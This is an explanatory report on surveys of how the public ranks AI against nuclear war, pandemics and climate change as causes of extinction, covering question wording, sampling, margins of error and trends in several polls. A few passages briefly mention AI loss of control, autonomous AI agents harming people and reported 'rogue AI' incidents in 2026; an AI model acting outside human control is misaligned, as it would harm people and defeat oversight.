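# How the public ranks AI among global threats: surveys comparing it with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

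## What these surveys ask and how to read them

Since 2016, pollsters have asked people which dangers might end humanity or do great harm worldwide, and how artificial intelligence (AI) compares with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In another poll that month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked American adults for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI. Both results can be true because someone who is somewhat concerned about AI but more concerned about nuclear weapons would be counted in the 46% but not the 4%. Much of the variation between polls comes from such differences in the questions, though opinion has also changed, most visibly in 2026.

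### The four threats

Respondents usually see only a label for each threat and have to imagine the details themselves. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of American citizens, used the labels "Nuclear war", "Global warming / climate change", "A pandemic" and "Robots / artificial intelligence", in a list that also included a solar flare and the bees dying out.

Three of the four threats are fairly familiar. A nuclear war would kill first by blast and radiation, but the larger danger to the world is smoke from burning cities, which could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. A pandemic kills by spreading faster than doctors can find a vaccine or treatment, and a laboratory could in principle make a germ worse than anything in nature. Climate change is slower. Heat, drought and flooding cut food supplies, and disease and conflict may follow.

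AI is harder to picture, because the word covers two different dangers. One is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, counts cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons as misuse. The other is loss of control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This can happen without anyone intending it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives nearly the same definition but includes a wider range of cases, such as AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. It also includes people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, so the two categories overlap.

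Most polls on extinction don't separate the risk of people misusing AI from the risk of AI acting on its own. When pollsters do separate them, more people worry about misuse. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. A high figure for "AI" therefore doesn't show how many people expect AI to attack humans on its own, although a label that begins with "Robots" probably does push respondents towards that idea.

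### Extinction, catastrophe and danger to one's own country

Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide without necessarily killing everyone. A war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history and would still leave about four billion people alive. Most specialists doubt that a nuclear war or a natural pandemic alone would kill everyone, though they still count both among the gravest dangers. A careful respondent could therefore rank nuclear war first among catastrophes and leave it off a list of extinction causes, but it is unclear how many respondents make this distinction.

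Questions about threats to one's own country also differ from questions about human extinction, and the two are easy to confuse. In a US presidential debate in September 2016, Donald Trump said that nuclear weapons, rather than global warming, were the biggest threat facing the United States. The next day, YouGov published *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016), with a headline describing nuclear weapons as "more dangerous than climate change". But YouGov had asked the British about the most likely cause of human extinction, for which 38% chose nuclear warfare and 31% chose climate change. These figures don't measure how people rank threats to the United States or Britain. Someone could think that climate change is the bigger danger to their own country but that nuclear war is more likely to cause human extinction.

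A reader commenting on the Rethink Priorities poll compared its percentages with forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where AI ranked first among the dangers instead of last. The forecasts gave the probability that each danger would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened, while the poll gave the share of people who picked each danger as the most likely cause of extinction. The pollsters replied that the raw numbers were not comparable. That seems right, because catastrophe and extinction are different outcomes and because a share of people is not a probability. The 42% who picked nuclear war, for example, might all have put the chance of it ending humanity at one in a thousand.

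### Four forms of question

The polls put their questions in four main ways.

- *Open question:* respondents answer in their own words and see no options. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years".
- *List question:* respondents see a fixed set of threats and choose one or a few. YouGov in 2025 offered eleven named threats, asked which were "the most likely to cause human extinction", and allowed up to three choices.
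- *Rating question:* respondents judge each threat by itself. In a second poll in April 2023 YouGov took nine threats and asked how likely each was to end the human race, and how concerned people were about it.
- *AI-only question:* respondents hear about the danger from AI with no other threat beside it. Earlier that month YouGov had asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

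An open question shows which threats are already on people's minds, and the share who name AI is its unprompted awareness. As Elsey and Moss point out, people can't name a threat they have never heard of, but open questions also miss threats that people would call likely if someone mentioned them. A list may suggest threats that people wouldn't have thought of, and they can't choose any that it leaves out. Listed threats also compete with each other when people can choose only a limited number. Ratings avoid this competition because people rate each threat separately. In YouGov's nine-threat poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including alien invasion. A question about AI alone can't show whether people fear it more or less than other threats.

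Results also depend on smaller choices, such as how replies to an open question are sorted and what time limit a question sets. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tracks public awareness of AI's dangers, counts the replies "robots" and "computers" as naming AI, but not "technology". Elsey and Moss set a limit of a hundred years, while YouGov's list question sets none, so its respondents may be thinking of the very distant future.

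### Who answers, and what chance can do

Many of these polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. Harvard Harris Poll (2026), for instance, recruits through various such panels to reduce the effect of any one panel's peculiarities. The alternative is a probability-based panel, such as the one described in AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). Recruiters for that panel pick American households at random, each with a known chance of selection, and then contact them by mail, email, telephone and in person.

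Neither kind of panel matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If people under 30 make up 10% of a sample and 20% of the country, each of their answers counts double and everyone else's counts for about 0.9. In practice, pollsters weight by many traits at once. YouGov in 2025 used gender, age, race, education, region, past votes, party and voter registration, and its respondents' weights ranged from 0.05 to 5.1. Rethink Priorities instead estimated how opinion varies with such traits, then predicted how a population with the right mix of them would answer.

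Weighting corrects only the imbalances that a pollster knows about and can measure. For example, people who join online panels might be unusually comfortable with technology. Rethink Priorities checked for this by weighting on how often people use the internet, which barely changed the results. If anything, infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI. The check could not cover people who are never online.

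Some respondents also don't answer sincerely. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes people who click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward, which inflates the figures for rare views. In one of Pew's experiments, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero. Low percentages in polls about extinction therefore deserve some suspicion. For example, a few of the 3% of Americans who choose a zombie apocalypse are surely joking.

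Survey answers written by chatbots are a newer worry, and so far perhaps a smaller one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study of 13 survey companies. Across 12 of them, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses contained text that a human probably did not write, but at the thirteenth the figure was around 16%. Prolific, which Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory use to find respondents, funded the study and built the detection tool.

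A convenience sample is weaker than any panel. It consists of whoever was at hand or chose to answer, such as a conference audience or a website's readers. It can show what those people think, but it is not a sound basis for estimating public opinion, however many people reply.

Even a perfect random sample would differ a little from the population by chance. The margin of error shows how large that difference is likely to be. It is usually given at 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 of every 100 such samples would land within that distance of the true figure. For a 50% result from 1,000 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin is smaller for results near 0% or 100%. For a 4% result from the same 1,000 people, it is about 1.2 points.

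Weighting widens the margin of error because a few heavily weighted people can shift the result. For the 1,128 people in YouGov's 2025 poll, the simple formula gives 2.9 points, but YouGov reports 3.8 after adjusting for its weights. Margins are much larger for subgroups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a margin of 3.5 points for its full sample of 1,330, but for the 115 political independents in it, the simple formula gives 9 points even before adjusting for weights. A change between two polls includes the sampling error of both. If each poll has 1,000 people and results near 50%, a change of less than about 4.4 points could be due to chance.

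These margins account only for chance. Calculating them for an opt-in panel also requires assuming that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample. Question wording and order can affect results too, as Fox News notes under one of its polls. The gap between 4% and 46% is far larger than any margin of error.

### Hearing of a danger, believing in it, wanting it dealt with first

Headline writers tend to run together three things that polls can measure separately.

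The first is whether people have heard of the danger. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in early 2026 how much they had "heard, read, or seen" about AI, and only 4% said they had heard nothing at all. But this question measures awareness of AI, not of any argument that it might kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory comes closer, but it calls people "aware" only if they name AI unprompted among the three most likely causes of extinction. Its measure combines having heard the idea with finding it plausible enough to write down, so someone who knows the argument well and thinks it is nonsense would count as unaware.

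Headlines usually reduce degrees of belief to a single number. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported on a September poll by the research firm Public First for Politico. Of Americans surveyed, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. So 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 17% expected AI to destroy humanity. The word "concerned" is even less precise. Rethink Priorities observed that people may use it to describe how probable they find an outcome, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it asked instead how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said a little or not at all.

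Pollsters also ask about priority, which is whether people want this danger dealt with before others. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for example, has voters choose "the biggest issue facing the country today". Such questions measure salience, or how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. Salience can be low even when belief in the danger is fairly common. In the poll behind The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, since a voter who can name only two issues may also care about a third.

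Conversely, in a British poll by YouGov (2022), 7% chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction, yet 43% wanted the government to be drawing up contingency plans for that threat. Wanting a plan doesn't mean making it the top priority, since in the same poll 84% wanted one for a pandemic and 72% wanted one in case the bees died out.

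## Who names AI without being prompted

Open-ended questions about extinction are rare because they take time and money. Elsey and Moss asked their question in a separate British survey because adding it to Rethink Priorities' large regular one would have cost too much. Most of the evidence on unprompted awareness of AI comes from that survey, which shows where AI ranks among the threats people name, and from a series of small American surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which shows change over time.

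### The American series

The Existential Risk Observatory surveys American adults who are fluent in English, recruiting them through the website Prolific. It asks them to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", starting with the most probable, but it counts a mention of AI equally wherever it appears in the list.

The share of respondents who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in August 2026. The margins of error in this table are calculated as if each wave were a random sample, and the last column gives the 95% interval for the change since the previous wave.

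| Wave | Americans asked | Named AI | Margin of error | Change since previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | about 350 | 7% | ±2.7 points | |
| April 2023 | about 350 | 12% | ±3.4 points | 1 to 10 points up |
| April 2024 | 300 | 15% | ±4.0 points | 3 down to 8 up |
| December 2025 | 300 | 24% | ±4.8 points | 3 to 15 points up |
| August 2026 | 300 | 34% | ±5.4 points | 3 to 17 points up |

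The Existential Risk Observatory now gives 300 as its sample size, but the first two waves were probably a little larger. Both were experiments on news coverage, with 50 people for each article or video. In December 2022 it tested ten items on 500 people. Seven of the items were in English and three in Dutch, which implies about 350 Americans and 150 Dutch people.

One Existential Risk Observatory report gives 350 participants for April 2023 and another gives 300. Both list the same seven items with 50 people each, so 350 looks right. The exact result for December 2022 was 6.9%, which matches 24 people out of 350 but no whole number out of 300. A sample of 300 would widen the margins of error by only a few tenths of a point.

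The first of those reports also describes the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%. The correct figure is 78%, because 12.3% is 178% of 6.9%.

### How much of the rise could be chance

Chance can't explain the rise over the whole series. It comes to 27 points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 33. The single steps are much less certain. For the latest one, from 24% to 34%, the margin of error is

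1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 points either way. Awareness very probably did rise between December 2025 and August 2026, but the true rise could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17.

The rise from 12% to 15% between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be chance. The interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 8, so the series gives no good evidence that awareness grew, though it doesn't show that awareness stayed the same either. When a reader asked in 2023 whether 300 people were enough, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a jump from 5% to 50%, but that detecting a one-point change would take a much larger one. These samples are also too small to reliably detect a real rise of 3 points in a year.

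More tentatively, the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years, and perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT. In the raw figures, the share rose by 9 points in the 20 months between April 2024 and December 2025, or 0.45 points a month, and then by 10 points in eight months, or 1.25 points a month. But the 95% interval for the difference between those rates runs from about −0.3 to 1.9 points a month, so the data are also consistent with steady growth.

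The interval is this wide partly because both growth rates depend on the December 2025 result. If chance made that result too low, the earlier growth would look too slow and the later growth too fast. If the true figure then was 28%, which is within the margin of error, growth would have been nearly steady, at 0.65 points a month before that wave and 0.75 after it. The Observatory says it has too few waves to be sure.

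### Careless answers, the panel and the news

The Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants don't take all the questions seriously, and some of their answers contradict each other, so the Observatory doesn't think the 34% means much by itself and trusts the trend more. That seems reasonable as long as about the same share of people answer carelessly each time.

Careless answers probably distort the results less here than in a list question, because someone clicking at random on a list will sometimes select AI, but someone typing nonsense into a box won't name it. Chatbots could be a bigger problem, since a participant who uses one to fill in the boxes may well submit an answer that includes AI. It is only a possibility, but if more people did this in 2026 than in 2022, it would push the later figures up.

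The panel isn't a cross-section of Americans either. Commenting on the Observatory's first wave, Peter Wildeford warned that people on Prolific are "quite liberal and quite educated" unless researchers reweight them. He added that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory describes no weighting. A constant lean would distort the share of people who name AI more than the trend in that share, though the direction of the distortion is hard to determine. In the British study, education made little difference to who named AI, and voters for a right-wing party were the most likely to name it.

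News coverage is harder to dismiss, because it can change the answers within minutes. In the first two waves, people answered the open question, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, then answered again. The 7% and 12% come from the first round of answers. Afterwards, 40% of the December 2022 participants either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, with figures for individual items ranging from 26% to 64%. In April 2023, the range was from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for one from The Economist.

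These experiments had no comparison group that saw something unrelated. People who are asked the same question again just after watching a video about AI can also guess what the researchers are hoping for. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than measured. Even so, it seems that many people who don't name AI will do so once reminded of it. The Observatory thinks that faster AI progress and the heavily reported "rogue AI" incidents of summer 2026 may have caused the latest rise. If so, some people who named AI in August might not have done so in a quieter month. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect lasted.

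The Observatory also has a stake in the result. Its director, Otto Barten, describes its work as informing the public debate to reduce the risk from AI, including by writing for TIME magazine. Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote one of the articles used in the April 2023 experiment. In an appeal for donations, Barten cited the 15% figure as a sign that too few people saw the problem. The Observatory could use a low figure to show that its work is needed, or a rising one to show that it may be succeeding. It isn't obvious which way this interest would bias the surveys, but it is a good reason to want someone else to ask the same question.

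### A larger study in Britain

Elsey and Moss asked nearly the same question in Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024, also through Prolific. Of the 1,496 people who began the survey, they removed 35 who lived in Northern Ireland, four who failed an attention check and five who gave repeated nonsense or no answer, which left 1,452. They then weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election.

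Participants learned the subject only after they had started, so an interest in extinction couldn't have led them to take part. The survey paid 30 pence and was expected to take two minutes, so the answers are mostly first thoughts, which is what open questions are used to collect.

Respondents named climate change most often (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes (10%) and far fewer than named asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events (25%). The simple margin of error for the 9% is about 1.5 points, and weighting makes it somewhat larger. AI therefore clearly ranks low, but the gap between it and natural disasters is too small to establish their order.

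Whether climate change or war came first among the British depends on how the answers are grouped. Many people wrote "war" or "World War Three" without mentioning nuclear weapons. Elsey and Moss counted these answers separately from "nuclear war", which put climate change first. When they combined all war and weapons of mass destruction, 75% of people had named something in that group, compared with 65% for climate change, pollution and other environmental damage combined.

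The answers give some reason to combine nuclear weapons with war, and climate change with the environment. People who named the first threat in either pair were especially unlikely to name the second. Elsey and Moss think many respondents saw each pair as a single threat and didn't want to use two of their three answers on it.

#### Differences between groups

About 130 people named AI, too few to show much about who they are. Men named it somewhat more often than women, but the true difference could be zero. Education made little or no difference, and the study reports no clear pattern by age.

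Differences between groups of people were clearer for the other threats. Men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. More educated people named nuclear weapons more often. Older people named climate change less often, though the effect was small. In the statistical model, someone with a 58% chance of naming it would have about a 51% chance if they were 20 years older and otherwise the same.

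Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often. Elsey and Moss found this surprising, because Reform's manifesto, unlike those of the other parties, didn't raise concerns about AI. They suggest that the form of the question may explain it, since Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left many of them with a free space for a less obvious answer. People who were neither White nor Asian also tended to name AI more often than White respondents did, perhaps for a similar reason, as they named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics less often.

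#### Threats named together

The limit of three answers also makes it hard to tell which fears go together. Each threat that someone names leaves fewer answers for the rest, so people who name one threat will tend to name any other less often, even if the two fears are unrelated.

Elsey and Moss tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they took the 1,302 people who had given exactly three usable answers and transformed the data to remove most of the built-in effect. Second, they shuffled the answers 1,000 times, keeping the total for each threat and the number of answers per person the same, to see which pairs occurred more or less often in the real answers than in the shuffled ones.

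Apart from the two overlapping pairs, few links between answers stood out. People who named nuclear weapons were a bit more likely to name cosmic events too, perhaps because both are sudden and easy to picture. People who named pandemics were less likely to name overpopulation. Elsey and Moss warn against reading much into either result, and they highlight no such link for AI. The study therefore doesn't show whether the people who fear AI are a distinct group or just people who worry about many dangers.

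### Sorting the answers

To count the free answers, Elsey and Moss drew up 18 categories of threat, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. They gave each distinct answer to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which chose a category and rated how well the answer fitted it. In a second pass, they gave the model the answer, the category and its definition, and it assessed whether the choice was right. A person then checked the results and corrected any errors. The ratings made this quicker because the checker could sort the answers by how doubtful they were.

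Many of the rules for classifying answers are judgement calls. "Rising sea levels" counted as climate change, but "drought" went under famine and water shortages. "Disease" counted as a pandemic, but "cancer" did not. The Observatory's task is simpler because it only has to decide whether an answer means AI.

| Answer | Existential Risk Observatory | Elsey and Moss |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" or "robots" | AI | AI |
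| "Computers" | AI | Probably general technology |
| "Technology" | Not AI | General technology |

The two schemes differ only on "computers" and similar words, which can make the Observatory's figure slightly higher. Neither counts "technology" as AI, but Elsey and Moss put such answers in a separate category, so readers who suspect that many of these people meant AI can see how many there were. Both schemes will miss some people who had AI in mind but wrote something vaguer, and will count some who wrote "robots" while thinking of a film.

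The estimates for Britain differ more, and coding probably can't explain why. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, lists an Observatory figure of 19% for the Netherlands and the UK. It gives no date or sample size, but it puts the figure next to the American rise from 7% to 15%, which suggests 2024. For Britain, 19% is twice what Elsey and Moss found. If coding alone caused the difference, about one Briton in ten would have had to write "computers" or something similar without also mentioning AI or robots. Chance could account for the gap only if the Observatory had surveyed no more than about 60 people.

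Differences in wording and weighting may have contributed to the gap. The Observatory asks for events that "could potentially" cause extinction, while Elsey and Moss asked, more strictly, for the things most likely to cause it. Without more detail about the 19%, the 9% is the better estimate for Britain in 2024 because its sample, weighting and coding rules are all public.

The Dutch figure is even harder to interpret. In December 2022 about 11% of the Dutch participants named AI, but there were only about 150 of them, so the margin of error was 5 points either way, and they may have been no more aware than the Americans were at the time. A rise from 11% to 19% would be substantial if the later sample was large enough, but PauseAI doesn't say whether it was.

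### People an open question misses

An open question with three spaces misses anyone who believes AI is dangerous, even quite likely to end humanity, but thinks of three other things first. This could be a lot of people in Britain, because war, climate change and pandemics come to mind easily and about 90% of the participants gave three usable answers.

The Observatory's first wave shows that some people who don't name AI still think it could cause human extinction. Besides the open question, it asked its 500 American and Dutch participants for the chance that AI would do so within a century. Before they saw any news item, their average answer was 13.5%, though only about 8% of them had named AI. Even if all of those who named it had answered 100%, they would have added only 8 points to the average. The other 5.5 points must have come from participants who hadn't named AI, whose average answer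 was therefore at least about 6%.

This doesn't mean they had been worrying about it. The Observatory finds that many people asked for a probability just write down a number, sometimes a high one, even if they don't see AI as a threat to humanity. That is partly why it prefers the open question.

A reader of the December 2025 results objected that participants might know the arguments about AI but still consider other dangers more likely. The Existential Risk Observatory agreed in principle but doubted that this made much difference. It said that very few people seriously worry about three other causes of human extinction, and that most see extinction as "extremely unlikely, almost absurd".

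This is probably true, but it doesn't answer the objection. People only need to think of three things to fill three spaces, whether or not they seriously worry about them, and the British results suggest that nearly everyone can. The same reply casts doubt on the answers of people who do name AI. If hardly anyone has three serious worries about extinction, some of the 34% presumably wrote AI because there was a third space to fill. An open question doesn't distinguish them from people who expect AI to kill everyone. As Elsey and Moss point out, it shows that people see something as a possible cause, but not how likely they think it is.

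The limited space for answers could even produce part of the trend. The first wave took place in December 2022, when COVID-19 was still a recent memory. If fewer Americans now think of pandemics, more of them have space to name AI, and the share naming it could rise without anyone becoming more afraid of it. This is unlikely to account for most of a 27-point rise, but the Observatory's series counts only the answers about AI, so it can't show how far mentions of other threats have fallen.

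## Choosing from a list of causes of extinction

List questions include AI among the options, so people don't have to think of it themselves. YouGov has the longest series of this kind. It shows people ten or eleven possible causes of human extinction and lets them choose up to three. It has asked the question in Britain at intervals since 2016, and in 2025 it also asked it in eight other countries. Besides AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, the options include an asteroid, a volcano or tsunami, a solar flare, the bees dying out, a religious apocalypse and an alien invasion.

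Respondents can choose more than one cause, so if 17% choose AI, some of them may still think that nuclear war is far more likely. In January 2022 the average respondent chose two causes, so the figures add up to about 200%. Shawcroft, vice chair of the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, writes in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* that two thirds of the British see nuclear war as the threat most likely to end humanity. The poll supports only the weaker claim that two thirds put nuclear war in their top three.

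The question also doesn't measure whether people expect extinction. In the same January 2022 YouGov survey, 9% of Britons thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, while 23% thought humans would never die out. Only 14% answered "don't know" when asked for the likely causes, so apparently about one person in ten, if not more, chose causes for something they believed would never happen.

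### The British series

The table gives the share of British adults who chose each threat. For the survey just after Russia invaded Ukraine, the figures for pandemics and AI are approximate, because YouGov reported only that every cause except nuclear war was "effectively unchanged". The source for January 2025, Shawcroft's article, gives a figure only for nuclear war.

| Survey | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Robots / AI |
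|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 5% |
| January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 30% | 7% |
| Early 2022, after the invasion | 61% | 41% | about 30% | about 7% |
| Mid-2023 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| January 2025 | about two thirds | – | – | – |

In January 2022, AI was near the bottom of the list, level with solar flares and well behind the decline of bees, which 16% chose. By mid-2023, AI's share had more than doubled, rising by 10 points. That is far too large a rise to be due to chance, which could explain a change of roughly 2 points with about 1,700 people in each survey.

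It is harder to tell when the rise happened. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two surveys. Shortly before the 2023 results appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov (2023) mentions both events and quotes a reply that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave the week before. Opinion may have shifted slowly over the 15 months, or much of the change may have come during a few days of alarming headlines.

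YouGov describes AI as the only cause that more people chose than 15 months earlier. This is true only if the comparison starts just after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the share choosing nuclear war had jumped to 61%. That share had also risen since January 2022, before the invasion, by 12 points.

Although more Britons chose AI as a cause of extinction, the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. YouGov also asked what first came to mind about AI, and 17% gave an answer related to an apocalypse, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

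The rise also seems to have stopped, at least for a while. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports answers to the same question from nine countries, including Britain, in August 2025. Between 9% and 16% of respondents chose AI in each country, so the British figure was at most 16%, about the same as in 2023 or a little lower.

### War, COVID-19 and headlines

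The invasion of Ukraine changed the answers more clearly than any other event. YouGov asked the question on 21–23 January 2022, a month before the invasion, and again soon after it. The share choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while the share choosing climate change moved by one point. Other causes could hold steady because many people hadn't used all three of their choices in January and could add nuclear war without dropping another cause.

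Some of this change was reasonable, because the invasion did make nuclear war more likely. But the question sets no time limit, and it seems unlikely that a few weeks of war would have changed so many answers if people had been thinking about the whole future of humanity. Many were probably choosing whatever looked most threatening at the time.

The change lasted, though. Nuclear war was still at 55% in mid-2023 and was at about two thirds in January 2025, when YouGov questioned 2,225 adults (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). By then, other events could have contributed.

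COVID-19 had much less effect on the figure for pandemics, which rose from 27% in 2016 to 30% in January 2022. YouGov considers this rise within the margin of error. But in the same survey, British support for government planning against pandemics was up 11 points.

Perhaps COVID-19 made pandemics seem more likely to happen but less likely to cause extinction. It killed millions of people without coming close to ending humanity, and some vaccines were ready within a year. When YouGov asked how the pandemic had affected people's confidence that humanity could survive a threat of extinction, 19% said their confidence had gone up, 25% said it had gone down and 45% said it hadn't changed. These effects may have largely cancelled out.

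The timing of the surveys may also matter. YouGov's account of the series compares 2016 directly with January 2022, almost two years into the pandemic. If the figure for pandemics jumped in spring 2020, as the figure for nuclear war did in 2022, it had time to fall back by January 2022.

COVID-19 may have changed older people's answers more than younger people's. In 2016, YouGov found that 18% of the youngest adults chose a pandemic, compared with 26–32% in the older age groups. In January 2022, the share was again 18% among people aged 18 to 24, but 38% among those over 65, who had been in much greater danger from the virus. The samples for each age group are small, so this is only suggestive.

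The AI figures from 2025 may therefore no longer hold. In September 2026, the risk of extinction from AI was suddenly all over the news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the uproar after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The same month, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain after a week of such warnings. If concern about AI responds to news as concern about nuclear war did in 2022, a list question asked that autumn could have given a much higher figure for AI than any in the table.

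### The United States in 2025

YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens the question in August 2025 and another 1,101 six weeks later, and published the survey as *The Rapture* (2025).

| Cause | 14–16 August | 25–27 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
| Global warming / climate change | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| A meteor / asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| Robots / artificial intelligence | 16% | 12% |
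| Volcano / tsunami | 15% | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 7% |
| A solar flare | 7% | 9% |
| A zombie apocalypse | 3% | 2% |
| An alien invasion | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 5% | 7% |
| Don't know | 10% | 14% |

The top four causes kept their order, but AI dropped from fifth place to seventh. Its share fell from 16% to 12%, barely more than the change of about 3.8 points that chance could produce after adjusting for the weights. The figure for bees also fell by 4 points, and Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds about bees in six weeks. The safest reading is that about one American in seven would have chosen AI in late summer 2025, and that its exact position among the mid-ranked threats means little.

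Before showing people the list, the September survey asked them about God, the Bible and the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. Some preachers had predicted the Rapture for 23 September, two days before the survey began. The share choosing "a religious apocalypse" rose by only 2 points, which could easily be chance, although the earlier questions might have been expected to push people towards that answer. The extra "don't know" answers may mean that the subject had put some people off guessing.

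Both American figures for AI are lower than the 24% who named it in the Existential Risk Observatory's open question that December. This is surprising, because a list reminds people of AI and so should produce a higher figure. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the two samples also differ in their weighting. The Observatory's question set a time limit, which may matter too, since asteroids and solar flares are easier to choose without one.

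The United States was at the top of the range in YouGov's comparison of nine countries, which also covered Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In all nine countries, nuclear war came first, chosen by 53–65% of respondents, and AI was far behind.

The countries differed much more in their general view of AI. About 38% of Americans and Britons had an unfavourable view of it, compared with 21% of Spaniards. In every country the most common expectation, held by 45–66%, was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Many people in all nine countries were therefore unhappy about AI but did not rank it among the most likely causes of human extinction.

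### Which groups choose AI

Climate change splits Americans by party more than any other cause on the list, while YouGov's August figures show almost no partisan split over nuclear war or AI.

| Cause | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| Robots / AI | 12% | 18% | 18% |

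The 6-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points for groups of this size. In September the two parties were equal on AI, with 9% of each choosing it, but the gap on climate change had grown from 44 points to 48.

People on the right may still be slightly more likely to choose AI. In Britain in January 2022, 10% of Conservative voters and 6% of Labour voters chose it. In Rethink Priorities' American poll of April 2023, which allowed a single choice, an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose it. Rethink Priorities suggested that some Republicans who didn't choose climate change chose AI instead. Elsey and Moss offered a similar explanation for the Reform voters in their British survey.

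If so, people on the right may choose AI more often because they have a choice left over, even if they are no more afraid of it. Results from an AI-only question fit this explanation. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. The list results by party, which show little division over AI, all predate the 2026 figures and may no longer hold.

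Age makes no consistent difference. In August 2025, 21% of Americans under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those over 65, but in September the share among under-30s was 11%. In the British survey of January 2022, the share was between 6% and 10% in every age group. The shares of men and women choosing AI were within a percentage point of each other in all three surveys.

The choice of other threats does vary by age and sex. Nearly half of Americans under 30 chose climate change in both surveys, compared with about a quarter of those aged 45 to 64. In Britain, 31% of men and 20% of women chose an asteroid, while 37% of men and 47% of women chose climate change.

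### One choice instead of three

AI's figure is much lower in a survey that allowed only one choice. Rethink Priorities offered 2,444 American adults five named causes and let them choose one. An estimated 42% chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. With a sample this large, AI's last place isn't due to chance, but the order of pandemics and asteroids is less certain.

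In the discussion below the poll, a reader compared these figures with forecasts. One of the pollsters replied that if many people thought AI was the second most likely cause, it would deserve a high place in the ranking, but their first choices alone would not show this.

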